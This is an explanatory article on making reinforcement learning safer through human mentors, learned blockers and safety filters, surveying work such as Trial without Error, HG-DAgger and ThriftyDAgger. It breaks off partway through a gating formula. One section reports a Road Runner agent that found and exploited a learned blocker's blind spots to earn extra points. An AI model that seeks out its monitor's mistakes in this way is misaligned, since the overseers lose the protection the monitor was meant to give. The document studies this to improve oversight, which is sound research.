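# Steering reinforcement learning toward safer policies with occasional human interventions

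## Why trial and error is dangerous and what a mentor changes

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns to make a series of decisions by acting on an environment, observing what follows and receiving a numerical score. This method suits problems where people can describe success but cannot specify how to achieve it, such as walking on legs or playing chess. An agent learns what an action does by taking it, so it makes mistakes during training, and outside a simulator some of those mistakes wreck equipment or injure people. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a robot that learns quickly by crashing repeatedly, and calls such a robot unacceptable however good it becomes.

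One response is to have a person, called the mentor, step in at a few moments during training to stop an action, take the controls or answer a question from the agent. Each of these moments is called an intervention.

For example, a robot might have to cross a corridor of square cells, and in each cell it can move forward, back, left or right. One cell is beside an open stairwell, and if the robot moves right from there, it falls and is destroyed. A catastrophe is an outcome, like this fall, that the mentor would not accept even once.

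### The parts of a reinforcement learner

A state describes the situation at one moment, here the cell the robot is in. An action is a choice available to the agent in that state. After each action, the environment returns a reward, a number such as 1 for reaching the far end of the corridor and 0 otherwise. Training changes the agent's policy, the rule that sets the probability of choosing each action in each state.

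The value of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from there onward if it follows its policy. Later rewards usually count for less, because each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. In an example from the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) with γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 to one that needs 17. Q(s, a) is the expected discounted total reward when the agent takes action a in state s and follows its policy afterwards.

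The agent does not know Q, so it learns an estimate, called the critic. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual cycle with a simulated running robot. After every step, the agent stores the state, action, reward and next state in a replay buffer, a memory that discards its oldest entries. The buffer in this example holds 100,000 steps, and each update draws 256 at random. The update moves the critic's score for each sampled action toward the reward that followed plus the discounted score of the next state. It then shifts the policy toward actions that the critic scores highly.

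The buffer mixes old and new behaviour, so this is off-policy learning, which means learning about one policy from data that another policy produced. That data can come from an earlier version of the agent or from a person, which is why a mentor's actions can serve as training data.

Exploration means trying actions that do not currently look best. The simplest method, ε-greedy, picks a random action with probability ε and otherwise picks the action with the highest score. Some exploration is necessary because the classical convergence proofs, as Vernade and colleagues explain, require the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often. In the corridor, that includes stepping right into the stairwell. The danger continues even after the critic has learned that this step is bad. With ε = 0.1 and four actions, the robot still steps right on one visit in 40 on average, or 25 falls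 per 1,000 visits.

### Heaven or Hell

No learning rule can guarantee that an agent with no prior knowledge will explore without ever taking the dangerous action. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) shows why with a toy problem called "Heaven or Hell". The agent starts in a state with two actions. Action 1 leads to high reward forever, action 2 leads to low reward forever, and neither can be undone.

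A second world could be identical except that the two actions have swapped effects. Before its first move, the agent has seen the same things in both worlds, so it must choose action 1 with the same probability p in both. It ends up in Hell with probability 1 − p in one world and p in the other, and at least one of these is a half or more. Better statistics cannot help, because the first informative observation arrives after the choice. Adding a third action that does nothing would let the agent avoid Hell, but an agent that waits forever never reaches Heaven.

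Most theory avoids the problem by assuming that every error is recoverable, either because engineers reset the agent to a starting position or because the agent can reach any state from any other. A less obvious way to avoid it is to compare the agent only with the best anyone could do from its present position. By that standard, an agent in Hell, where no action makes any difference, is a success. Plaut and colleagues object that a robotic vehicle cannot make up for a crash by driving superbly afterwards.

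Designers can also use prior knowledge to make learning safer, by telling the agent which actions are forbidden or giving it one policy they know to be safe. But people often use reinforcement learning because they lack a full description of the environment. Training in a simulator has a similar limitation because the simulator contains only the hazards its builders thought of, and an agent working in the open world will meet others.

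The remaining option is outside help. In Heaven or Hell, the agent can learn what it needs by asking one question of someone who knows the answer, without trying either action. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2024) approach the problem from the practical side in their survey, *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, and likewise find that an agent cannot wholly avoid harm while exploring unless it has some outside knowledge. Plaut and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, an agent can approach its mentor's performance while asking for help less and less often.

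### What a mentor can do

The smallest intervention is a block, in which the mentor stops an action the agent proposes and substitutes a safe one. In a takeover, the mentor controls the agent for several steps and then hands control back. The driving experiments in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation* (Peng, Mo and colleagues, 2025) use takeovers. A person watches the car, presses a button when something looks wrong, and drives until they release it. In the work of Plaut and colleagues, the agent instead decides when to ask for help, and the mentor then shows what they would do in the current state.

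These arrangements differ in who has to notice the danger. A mentor who only answers requests saves a lot of time, but gives no protection when the agent mistakes an unfamiliar situation for a familiar one. Peng and colleagues make this point about self-driving cars with a person on board, who would be exposed to any danger the software failed to ask about.

All three fit one formula. The gate is the rule, human or automatic, that decides when the mentor acts. Write g for the probability that it gives control to the mentor in state s. The actions that reach the environment then come from a mixture, the behaviour policy:

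π_behaviour(a | s) = g · π_mentor(a | s) + (1 − g) · π_agent(a | s)

When the gate g is 0, the agent learns alone, and when it is 1, the mentor does everything. In *Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations* (Xue, Peng and colleagues, 2023), g is a function that equals 0 or 1 in each state. *Inspiration Learning through Preferences* (2018) describes DAgger, an older imitation-learning method that has the same form but with a weight β in place of g. In DAgger, whether the agent or the mentor acts is chosen at random.

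When a mentor blocks actions, the gate depends on both the state and the proposed action, and the second term covers only the proposals the mentor lets through. Suppose the robot beside the stairwell chooses among its four moves at random, and the mentor turns every step to the right into a step forward. Then g is 1/4 at that cell, and the robot goes forward half the time, back a quarter of the time, left a quarter of the time, and never right.

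Without a mentor, the expected number of falls over 1,000 such random choices is 250, and a robot is lost in each. With a perfect mentor there are none. With a mentor who catches 99% of the dangerous moves, the expected number is 1,000 × 1/4 × 1/100 = 2.5. That is a hundredfold improvement, but if even one fall is unacceptable, the chance of getting through all 1,000 choices without a fall matters more. That chance is 0.9975^1,000, or about 8%.

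So the mentor's reliability matters as much as their presence. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez likewise say that human takeover guarantees zero violations only if the human always supplies the right action, and that the human effort required becomes prohibitive in complex environments. In the corridor, the perfect mentor intervenes 250 times but has to watch all 1,000 choices.

The mixture also changes the agent's training data, which come from the behaviour policy. The agent's own policy will eventually act alone and may visit different states. Xue and colleagues prove that the distance between the two distributions of visited states is at most βγ/(1 − γ) times the average difference between the mentor's and the agent's choices. The intervention rate β is the share of steps on which the mentor acts, with extra weight for states where the mentor and agent disagree. Rarer intervention therefore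 tightens the bound, but at γ = 0.99 the factor γ/(1 − γ) is 99. Both the distance and the average difference range from 0 to 2, so if the mentor's and the agent's choices differ by 0.5 on average, the bound is informative only when β is below about 4%.

### From advice to protocol programs

People were advising learning agents long before anyone treated this mainly as a safety measure. Maclin and Shavlik wrote about advice-taking reinforcement learners in 1996, and in 2006 Thomaz and Breazeal studied human teachers who gave feedback and guidance. Knox and Stone introduced TAMER in 2009, in which a person watches the agent and supplies the reward by hand. Torrey and Taylor asked in 2013 how one agent should advise another when it can give only limited advice. Many of these schemes depended on a particular learning algorithm, unlike the one Abel, Salvatier and colleagues proposed in *Agent-Agnostic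 Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2017).

A protocol program is software that sits between the agent and the environment and passes messages in both directions. The human acts only through this program, which can change the states the agent sees, the rewards it receives or the actions it sends out. The protocol treats the agent as a black box, so it works with any learner. The drawback is that the agent cannot ask the human useful questions, and the human cannot tailor advice to what the agent has already learned.

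Abel and colleagues illustrate blocking with a grid that contains a goal worth 1 and lava pits worth −200. When the agent tries to step into a pit, the program stops the action from reaching the environment. The agent instead observes that it is still in the same cell and receives a reward of −200 or lower. It becomes less likely to repeat the move, though it never fell in and has no sign that a human was involved.

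The mentor's knowledge need not be exact. Suppose the mentor's estimate of Q is never off by more than β (here an error size, not an intervention rate), and the program blocks every action that the mentor scores more than 2β below the top-scored one. The best action is never blocked, because even if the mentor scores it β too low and a rival β too high, it falls at most 2β behind. By the same arithmetic, every action that remains is at most 4β worse than the best. On the lava grid, a mentor whose estimates were off by as much as 20 would still block every move into a pit.

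Abel and colleagues' proof limits the loss from each individual choice, although they state the result as a limit on the agent's total loss. An agent that lost 4β at every step could lose as much as 4β/(1 − γ) overall.

They also point out that a slow car can brake just before an obstacle, while a fast one cannot. At high speed, blocking the last action before the crash is too late, so the mentor has to recognise the danger earlier.

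### Two aims that are easy to confuse

"Safe" reinforcement learning can mean fewer accidents while the agent trains, or a policy that causes fewer accidents afterward. The definition that Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez adopt from earlier work allows either, since it covers safety during "the learning and/or deployment processes". Standard algorithms aim only at the final policy, and Vernade and colleagues note that they were not designed to perform well during learning. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) instead scores safety during learning. It multiplies together the chances of avoiding catastrophe at every step, which is how we got the 8% for the corridor, and does not score a final policy separately. Peng and colleagues want the same button press to keep the car on the road during training and to produce a policy that later needs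 less correction.

A method can achieve either aim without the other. Suppose the mentor in the corridor silently replaces each step to the right with a step forward, and the replay buffer records only the forward move. Training passes without a fall, but the buffer holds no example of a step to the right, so the critic's score for that move is a guess. If the policy at that cell is still random when the mentor leaves, the next 1,000 visits will produce the 250 falls that the mentor had prevented. A robot that trained alone might by then avoid the stairwell reliably, but only after falls that destroyed several robots.

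Abel and colleagues measured both final performance and total return during training in Catcher, a simplified version of the video game Pong, with a large penalty added whenever the paddle exceeded a speed limit. One agent learned with the penalty alone. For the other, a program standing in for the human blocked every move that would break the limit. After 400,000 actions, the unblocked agent had learned to avoid high speeds, and its average performance over 16 runs was close to that of the blocked agent, but its total return over training was about five times worse.

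Nearly all the benefit of blocking in that test therefore came during training. The comparison doesn't show how the blocked agent would have played without the program, because blocking stayed on throughout. Testing that would have required running the agent's policy with neither a mentor nor a program to stop it.

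## Blocking catastrophic actions during training

A human mentor can block dangerous actions only while watching, and an agent may need tens of millions of steps to learn a video game. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) had people watch only the first few hours of training, then handed the job to a blocker, a classifier that estimates whether the mentor would have blocked a proposed action in a given state.

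### Replacing the mentor with a classifier

Training starts with an untrained agent and a mentor who sees the current state and the agent's proposed action at every step. If the action would cause a catastrophe, the mentor sends a safe action to the environment instead, and the agent receives a penalty in place of the reward for that step. The mentor allows actions that are poor but not catastrophic, such as a self-driving car going too slowly.

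The penalty gives the agent information that a silent block would hide, as in the corridor example. *Look Before You Leap* (Xu, Liu et al., 2021) tested a similar scheme that blocked actions without a penalty. A simulated puck earned 100 for reaching a random target and lost 100 for entering a forbidden area. A puck that ignored the area would cross it in about a quarter of episodes and average 3/4 × 100 − 1/4 × 100 = 50. The agent trained without the penalty did better than 50, but only because the blocker sometimes failed during training and the agent learned from the accidents, and it never settled on the best policy.

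For every step the mentor watches, a dataset also records the state, the proposed action and whether the mentor blocked it. The researchers pause the game and train the blocker on these examples. Saunders and colleagues used a convolutional neural network, a common type of network for images, for the blocker. The network takes a game frame and a proposed action and outputs a number between 0 and 1. The blocker stops any action whose number exceeds a threshold.

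The choice of threshold matters because a needless block slows the agent's learning only a little, while a missed catastrophe defeats the purpose of the scheme. The researchers started with a very low threshold, which blocked many safe actions, and gradually raised it until the agent could learn the game.

Once the blocker performs well on examples held back from its training, the mentor leaves and the blocker stays permanently. It also needs a replacement for each action it blocks. A more complete version would learn the mentor's replacements too, but Saunders and colleagues used simple rules. In Pong the replacement was always "up", and in Space Invaders it was the agent's chosen action without the shot. In Road Runner the agent took the penalty and had to choose again. The blocker always allowed the action it rated least dangerous, so the agent could not get stuck.

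### Three Atari games

Atari video games have no real catastrophes, so the researchers chose certain outcomes to treat as catastrophic. In Pong, where the agent moves a paddle up and down to return a ball, the catastrophe was moving the paddle near the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, it was shooting the agent's own defensive barriers. In Road Runner, where a coyote chases a bird that collects seed, it was losing a life on the first level.

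Two authors acted as mentors for 4.5 hours, with the game slowed down so they could react. The blocker then supervised 12 to 24 hours of training at normal speed. In Pong and Space Invaders, the agents learned to play well and caused no catastrophes, whereas agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 in each game. In Road Runner, the scheme cut deaths from 0.005 per frame to 0.0001, a fiftyfold reduction that still left about 100 deaths per million frames.

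The successful blockers were small networks that learned from little data. The one for Pong needed only 120 examples of attempted catastrophes, among about 20,000 observations. It blocked every catastrophe when Saunders and colleagues tested it on agents it had not been trained with, including one that used a different learning algorithm and one that had previously been rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. Pong was an easy case, however, because whether the paddle is in the zone depends only on its height.

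Collecting examples was harder in Space Invaders. The agent starts on the left of the screen, and after the mentor blocked it from shooting the left barrier, it stayed to the left of that barrier, where it avoided the penalty. For many episodes it never went under the other two barriers, so the mentor couldn't label shots at them. The researchers estimated that getting enough examples this way would take 70 hours of labelling. Instead, they started some episodes in the centre or on the right, and restored the usual starting position once the mentor had finished. The blocker learns from attempted catastrophes, so it gets fewer examples when the agent responds well to blocking and soon stops attempting them.

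### Why penalties alone did not stop the catastrophes

For comparison, the researchers trained agents that received the penalty but were no longer blocked after the initial period of human oversight. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than the most an agent could otherwise earn in an episode, so no score could make up for a catastrophe. These agents caused far fewer catastrophes than agents with no oversight, but they never stopped causing them. Space Invaders was a weaker test of penalties because its learning algorithm clipped every reward to +1 or −1, so a penalty could not outweigh a whole episode's score.

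There were two plausible reasons why the catastrophes continued. The Pong agent picks its actions at random according to its policy's probabilities, so it might occasionally pick a bad one. Or it might have forgotten that the action was bad. A neural network uses the same weights for everything it learns, so training on new data can overwrite what it learned earlier. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, whether or not the task involves any danger.

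Saunders and colleagues distinguished between these explanations by counting how often the blocked Pong agent attempted a catastrophe after it mastered the game. They varied whether the agent chose at random or always took its most probable action. They also varied the learning rate, which sets how much each update changes the network. At zero, the network stops changing.

| How the agent chose its actions | Learning rate | Attempted catastrophes per episode (standard error) |
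|---|---|---|
| At random, by probability | 0.0001 | 0.012 (0.004) |
| Always the most probable | 0.0001 | 0.079 (0.017) |
| At random, by probability | 0 | 0.003 (0.001) |
| Always the most probable | 0 | 0 (0) |

While learning continued, removing the randomness from the agent's choices raised the rate of attempted catastrophic actions. Setting the learning rate to zero cut attempts by three quarters for the agent that chose at random, and to zero for the agent that did not. Continued learning was therefore responsible for most of the attempts. In an agent that had already mastered Pong, the probability of taking a catastrophic action kept moving between one in a billion and 0.3. These swings limit the test a little, because the rate of attempts by a network that has stopped learning depends partly on when the researchers froze it.

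The agent forgets the penalty because, once it avoids the forbidden zone, its new experience contains no examples of what happens there, and further updates gradually erase what it learned. It then tries the action again, receives the penalty and relearns. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2018) call this cycle the "Sisyphean curse", an existing term, in a shorter conference version of *Trial without Error*. The blocker avoids the cycle because its weights stay fixed after the mentor leaves.

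Another remedy is to keep reminding the agent of danger, which Xu and colleagues did by dividing its replay buffer into safe and unsafe parts so that the unsafe experiences would not be lost. With this change, their version of the Saunders scheme caused significantly fewer catastrophes than the underlying learning algorithm alone, even in tasks where the blocking itself worked poorly. On its own, that algorithm kept causing catastrophes after its performance had levelled off.

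*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows a similar pattern in small grid worlds with lava, comparing agents with and without a shield that removes unsafe actions from their choices. The unshielded agent learned the task reasonably well but kept committing safety violations throughout training, while the shielded agents committed only a few. Its software computes the shields from a complete model of the grid, so they need no human labels, but the method works only when someone can write such a model.

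### How the Road Runner agent got past the blocker

In Road Runner, an agent can score more by dying at the right moment, because it then repeats part of the first level, where points come more easily than on the second. Learning agents often discover this trick, and a blocker that prevented every death on the first level would have ruled it out.

With the first blocker, deaths were rare early in training, but after 16 million frames the death rate climbed almost to that of an agent with no oversight. Videos showed that the agent had learned to move along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the coyote. This position looked unlike the others in the game, and the blocker apparently did not detect the danger.

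A good score on held-out examples could not have revealed this problem, because those examples came from the same few hours of play as the training data. As the agent learned, its behaviour changed, and so did the states the blocker had to judge. The agent was penalised for deaths the blocker prevented but could earn extra points from deaths it missed, so ordinary reward-seeking led the agent to the blocker's mistakes. In preliminary experiments, agents had found different mistakes in an even earlier blocker.

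Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in the 20,000 training frames, then retrained the blocker. The average death rate fell from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001, so labelling errors had caused a large part of the failure. But the correction added no new kinds of state to the data, and the agent kept dying. The researchers suggested bringing the mentor back for more oversight as the agent's behaviour changes.

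### When a last-moment block works

All the catastrophes in these experiments were "locally avoidable", meaning that the right action just before the catastrophe would prevent it. A paddle about to enter the forbidden zone can still move up. Losing a point in Pong is different, because the decisive mistake may have come hundreds of frames before the ball goes past. To prevent locally avoidable catastrophes, the mentors had to notice the danger and know one action that averted it, but they did not have to be good at the game.

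Xu and colleagues built two versions of their puck task that isolate this condition. Both pucks have a top speed of 0.025 units per step. The first can change its speed by 0.025 per step, so it can stop in one step. The second can change its speed by only 0.002 per step, so it takes 13 steps to stop from full speed. The Saunders scheme protected the first puck but failed with the second.

To solve this, the researchers had the agent learn a model of how the environment responds to its actions. Before each real step, the agent uses the model to simulate several further steps of its current policy. Four blockers, trained on human labels, score every simulated state. If the average score for any state exceeds the threshold, a planning program takes over and searches for a safer action. With this method, both pucks had almost no catastrophes. The person only had to label contact with the obstacle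 itself, which took about three hours. The researchers still had to choose how many steps to simulate, and too few would bring back the original problem.

*FAITH* (2026) describes a learned filter that steers a humanoid robot toward the action with the least predicted harm when no safe action is left. After a strong push near a person, the robot gives up its balance and falls away from them. In a separate walking task, the robot had a safety rate of 99.95% with the filter and kept 97% of the reward it earned without it.

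The blocker must also be able to recognise the catastrophe from its inputs. Many newer blockers use a compressed code that another network computes from camera images. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out that a safe state and an unsafe one can have the same code, so the blocker must treat them the same way. More labels would not help, because the code lacks the information needed to tell the two states apart.

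Finally, events must be slow enough for a person to react. Engineers can slow down a video game but not a falling object, and even where they can slow things down, learning may then take too long. The mentor also has to be present when the catastrophes occur. They occurred from the start in the three Atari games, but Saunders and colleagues estimated that a game with hazards spread over many rooms would take at least a year of watching.

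### Learned blockers since 2025

Recent work on learned blockers, which many papers call safety filters, has focused on robots with cameras. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, had a robot arm lift an open bag of sweets without spilling any. They recorded 1,300 attempts and random movements, including 150 deliberate demonstrations of spilling, and labelled the visible failures by hand. Labelling recordings doesn't require anyone to react in real time, but the failures have to happen first, which would be unacceptable if they caused injuries.

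From the labels, the researchers trained a classifier whose score ℓ(z) is negative when state z is a failure. They also trained a world model, a network that predicts the next state z′ after each action. In its simplest form, the safety value of a state is then:

V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max over actions of V(z′) }

The safety value at z is the worst score the robot will encounter if it acts as safely as it can from z onward. A negative value means the robot can't avoid failure. In a simulated task where the robot must not knock over blocks, the safety value was already negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, while the classifier detected the failure at step 28, when they had fallen. The simulator's labels marked only blocks that had already fallen, so the earlier warning came from the system's own predictions.

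On the real arm, the filter cut the number of runs with a spill by 63.6% for a poorly trained policy. About a quarter of the 15 filtered runs still had a spill, usually of less than 5% of the bag. The policy had finished learning before the test, so, unlike the Road Runner agent, it was not adapting to the filter's mistakes.

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) addressed states unlike any in the training data. The method trains several networks to predict the next state. Their predictions tend to be similar in familiar situations and different in unfamiliar ones, so the filter treats large differences as a failure. Such a check might have caught the walk along the top of the screen in Road Runner. In a simulated task where a robot pulls a block out of a stack, the failure rate was 41% without a filter, 30% with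 the earlier filter and 20% with the new one. The new filter also overrode the policy 38% of the time, compared with 7% for the earlier filter, and the robot ran out of time more often.

*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) uses conformal prediction to set the threshold more systematically for a robot handling a bottle that may spill. The method collects past actions that caused spills, checks the probability of failure the model gave each one, and sets the threshold low enough to catch a chosen share of them. With 99 recorded spills and a target of 95%, the threshold has to catch 95 of the 99. A new action that would cause a spill under the same conditions will then trigger the backup controller with at least 95% probability.

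This kind of guarantee needs many recorded failures, because with n failures the lowest miss rate it can guarantee is 1/(n + 1). For the 120 catastrophes in the Pong data, that would have been 1 in 121, even though the blocker missed none in practice. The guarantee also assumes that new cases resemble the recorded ones, which stops being true once an agent learns to behave differently.

*Failure-Aware RL* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) reports a more direct test, in which an agent kept learning on a real robot. A person first steered the robot arm by remote control through successful attempts, typical failures and recoveries, which took 30 to 60 minutes per task. One network learned to predict failures a few steps ahead, and a separate policy learned to steer away from them. Both stayed fixed while the agent practised for 50 episodes. Failures fell by 73.1% on average compared with ordinary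 training, and final performance was 11.3% higher. In a million steps of a simulated pushing task, however, about 950 episodes still included a failure. These results are closer to those for Road Runner than for Pong, although the tasks are much harder than an Atari game.

A fixed blocker can go out of date as the agent changes, and frequent retraining is one answer. *ActProbe* (2026) describes a failure detector that is retrained from scratch every time a robot's policy is updated. It learns from up to 400 recent episodes and a permanent set of 200 older ones. Without the older set, the detector would have too few failures to learn from as the robot improved. Its labels record only whether the robot completed its task, so a person would still have to provide the mentor's blocks.

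Automating labels is another way to keep them current. In *ShieldVLA* (2026), a model that interprets images replaces manual labelling by scoring the danger in each scene against written criteria. Across five sets of robot tasks, this reduced the total cost of safety violations by an average of 57% compared with SafeVLA, an earlier method. People still decide what counts as dangerous when they write the criteria. However, the approach adds a new source of wrong labels, which matters because 20 minutes of wrong labels made a twentyfold difference in Road Runner.

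### Keeping the blocker for good

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a perfect permanent blocker does not limit how well the agent can ever perform. A perfect blocker replaces an action only if the action could take the agent out of the set of states in which it can still avoid failure forever. This extends last-moment blocking to catastrophes that develop slowly, because the blocker acts at the last point at which the agent can still be saved.

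Under this filter, an agent that starts in the safe set never leaves it, whatever actions it proposes during training. The filter also doesn't reduce the best long-run performance a safe policy can achieve, because it makes every policy safe and leaves already safe policies unchanged. On a standard set of simulated tasks, the researchers recorded no violations during training, and the filtered agents' final performance matched or exceeded that of unfiltered agents.

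A blocker trained on human labels will not be perfect in this sense. Missing a dangerous action breaks the safety guarantee, and blocking a safe one may make the best policy unavailable. The proof also applies only while the blocker stays in place. In the setting that Oh and colleagues analyse, the agent receives no penalty when the blocker replaces its action, so it has no reason to stop proposing dangerous ones. A policy that is optimal with the blocker may therefore cause a catastrophe as soon as someone removes it. The Saunders scheme does penalise the agent, but the Pong agent trained with that penalty still attempted a catastrophe about once every 80 episodes.

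## Choosing who decides when the mentor steps in

The mentors in the Atari experiments had to check every action the agent proposed. With takeovers or requests for help, nobody checks each action in advance, so safety depends on the person or the agent noticing that something is wrong.

### A person who watches

*HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) lets the person decide when to take control and when to give it back, whereas DAgger switches control at random. People drive badly under random switching because they steer by feeling how the car responds, and the car doesn't respond to their steering while the agent has control. The driver experiences this as a lag and may change how they steer to compensate, so the agent learns from distorted examples.

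In HG-DAgger, the driver takes over by turning the wheel and keeps control until they press a button to hand it back. The gate is:

g(s) = 0 if s is in the permitted set, and 1 otherwise

The permitted set contains the states the driver considers safe, and nobody writes it down. The agent is then trained to imitate what the driver did during takeovers.

Kelly and colleagues tested this on a real car that had to weave between simulated parked cars. Over 5,000 recorded steps, the HG-DAgger policy never hit anything or left the road. The DAgger policy had one collision and left the road once, and a policy trained only on ordinary demonstrations had one collision and left the road six times. They acknowledge that these numbers are too small for a firm ranking. A separate safety driver monitored the car throughout, so the experiment did not rely on the mentor alone to decide when to step in.

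The mentor has to watch constantly and react quickly. Kelly and colleagues say their method is unsuitable where an expert cannot quickly recognise and respond to an unsafe situation.

A person's takeovers can also help build an automatic gate. The agent in HG-DAgger is a group of neural networks, and its "doubt" measures how much their proposed actions differ. The researchers recorded the doubt at each takeover and used the average over the last quarter of takeovers as a threshold. In simulation, cars that started in states above the threshold crashed 12 times as often per metre as cars that started below it. The researchers used the threshold only to assess the finished policy, but suggested it could one day trigger a switch to a safer controller.

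### An agent that asks

Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, had a robot ask for help when either of two scores was too high. The novelty score, like doubt, measures how much several networks disagree. It misses states that are familiar but difficult, such as the moment when a robot must lower a ring over a peg. The risk score covers those:

risk(s) = 1 − Q_goal(s, a)

Here Q_goal is the estimated chance that the robot will reach its goal after taking its chosen action a in state s, with later success counting for less.

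The person sets a budget for how often the robot may ask for help. With a budget of 1%, the thresholds for novelty and risk are each set at the level that only 1% of the robot's past states exceeded. In the ring task, novelty triggered a request on 1.15% of steps and risk on 0.79%, so together they came to nearly twice the budget. After a request, the person keeps control until the robot's proposed action is close to their own and the risk has fallen below its median. This stricter condition for returning control prevents repeated switching.

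The robot trained with ThriftyDAgger completed 73 of 100 test runs unassisted, and the one trained with HG-DAgger completed 57. ThriftyDAgger needed fewer interventions per successful training episode (0.88 against 1.49), but the person took more actions (43.6 against 20.3). Hoque and colleagues define the burden on the person as the number of interventions multiplied by the average length of an intervention plus the time lost in switching. By that formula, ThriftyDAgger is less work only if each switch takes the person at least as long as 38 steps of control. The formula leaves out the time that HG-DAgger's mentor spends watching, which matters more when one person supervises several robots. Ten volunteers who each supervised three simulated robots completed an average of 9.2 tasks with ThriftyDAgger and 5.1 with HG-DAgger. With ThriftyDAgger, they also played a card-matching game between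 requests.

"Risk" in this method means failing at the task, so a robot that will succeed after knocking over a glass has a low risk score. The thresholds are also relative, so if 5% of states are dangerous, a threshold that flags the riskiest 1% will miss most of them.

Scores like these can also fail to track danger. *Policy Optimization under Imperfect Human Interactions with Agent-Gated Shared Autonomy*, by Xue, An and Yan, gives an example from a driving simulator. A gate based on uncertainty was unlikely to trigger a request for help even though the car was pointing in a dangerous direction. Another gate, trained to imitate people's takeovers, was likely to trigger one when the car was safe, probably because people had been overcautious near hazards.

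AGSA uses reinforcement learning to train a gate that chooses between asking a person to take over and not asking. The gate asks when its critic scores asking higher. The person then drives for a fixed number of steps, and judges whether the request was justified and whether this stretch of driving went better than the previous one. The gate's reward comes from these judgements, which the person can make without having to react in real time.

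The researchers tested AGSA with students who were new to the simulator, and added random delays to imitate remote control. The students were involved in 7,900 of 20,000 training steps, whereas two methods in which the mentor decides when to step in needed someone for all 20,000. The total safety cost during training, which reflects collisions and leaving the road, was 51 with AGSA, compared with 63 and 64 for the other two. The delays may have favoured AGSA, because a mentor who has to watch for problems depends more on quick reactions.

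The finished AGSA policy completed 40% of its test drives, against 19% for RLIF, the more successful of the two human-gated methods. But its safety cost per drive was also higher, at 5.78 compared with 3.90. Its reward per drive was higher by a similar proportion, so the AGSA car may have had more accidents partly because it drove further.

AGSA's weakness is that people judge only the requests the gate makes, so the gate gets no feedback when it fails to make one in a dangerous state.

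*When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) studies agents that get stuck, such as a robot arm that has pushed a mug off the table. A classifier estimates the probability that the agent can still get back to its starting conditions, and the agent asks for help when this probability falls below 0.5. A person then puts everything back in place and labels which recent states were irreversible.

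Labelling takes little work, because every state that follows an irreversible one is also irreversible. The person only has to find the first one. They can check the middle of the recording, discard the half that cannot contain it, and repeat. This takes about 15 labels for 25,000 steps. The agent asked for help about once every 25,000 steps in two simulated object-handling tasks. It also learned to avoid irreversible states, because training gave them a lower value than any other outcome.

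The agent usually asks for help after it has made the mistake. That is acceptable when someone only has to pick up a mug, but too late when the robot has fallen down a stairwell. The classifier may also fail to recognise a kind of trap that the agent first meets late in training. Xie and colleagues warn that such errors can greatly delay the next request.

*MixUCB* (Su, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) links the decision to ask for help to how bad an action could be. The method applies to single decisions, such as choosing a treatment for a patient, where one choice does not affect the next situation. The algorithm keeps a set of reward functions that fit the data so far, which gives each action an optimistic and a pessimistic estimate of its reward. It selects the action with the highest optimistic estimate and asks for help if the gap between that action's two estimates is at least a threshold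 Δ.

For example, treatment A might have an estimated benefit between 0.5 and 0.9, and treatment B between 0.6 and 0.7. The algorithm selects A because 0.9 is the highest optimistic estimate. A's gap of 0.4 exceeds Δ = 0.3, which triggers a request for help. If more data narrowed A's range to between 0.7 and 0.9, the algorithm would choose A without help. B's benefit cannot exceed 0.7. No alternative can be better than the selected action's optimistic estimate, so an action taken without help is never worse than the best one by more than Δ.

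The person only has to choose an action. In a test with synthetic data, the algorithm stopped making requests after about 100 of 300 decisions when it received only the person's choice, and after fewer than 30 when it also received the result. A smaller Δ gives more protection but requires more requests. Su and colleagues prove an upper limit on the number of requests, and halving Δ quadruples that limit.

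The guarantee holds only if the true reward function is in the set. In their experiments, Su and colleagues assumed that reward was a linear function of the available measurements. On a set of medical images, this assumption was badly wrong. Even the best linear model of reward, fitted with all the data in advance, earned only about a tenth as much as a linear model that predicted the correct action directly. When the assumption is wrong, the two estimates can be close together even though both are wrong, so the algorithm doesn't query the mentor.

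### What makes people step in

Designers who let the human decide when to step in often assume that people respond to individual bad actions. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption before proposing their own learning algorithm. Eight people with experience in robot teleoperation supervised a simulated arm on three tasks. The 24 training runs produced about 200,000 steps, about 40,000 of them under human control.

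The researchers trained a separate expert policy for each task and used its values, Q* and V*, as a yardstick. These values are higher when the expert could finish the task sooner. The robot's individual actions scored about the same whether or not a person stepped in. The difference was in the robot's recent progress, because people tended to take over after V* had levelled off or fallen. The researchers turned this into a gate for simulated mentors:

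g = p₁ if V*(s_t) − V*(s_{t−k}) < δ, and p₀ otherwise

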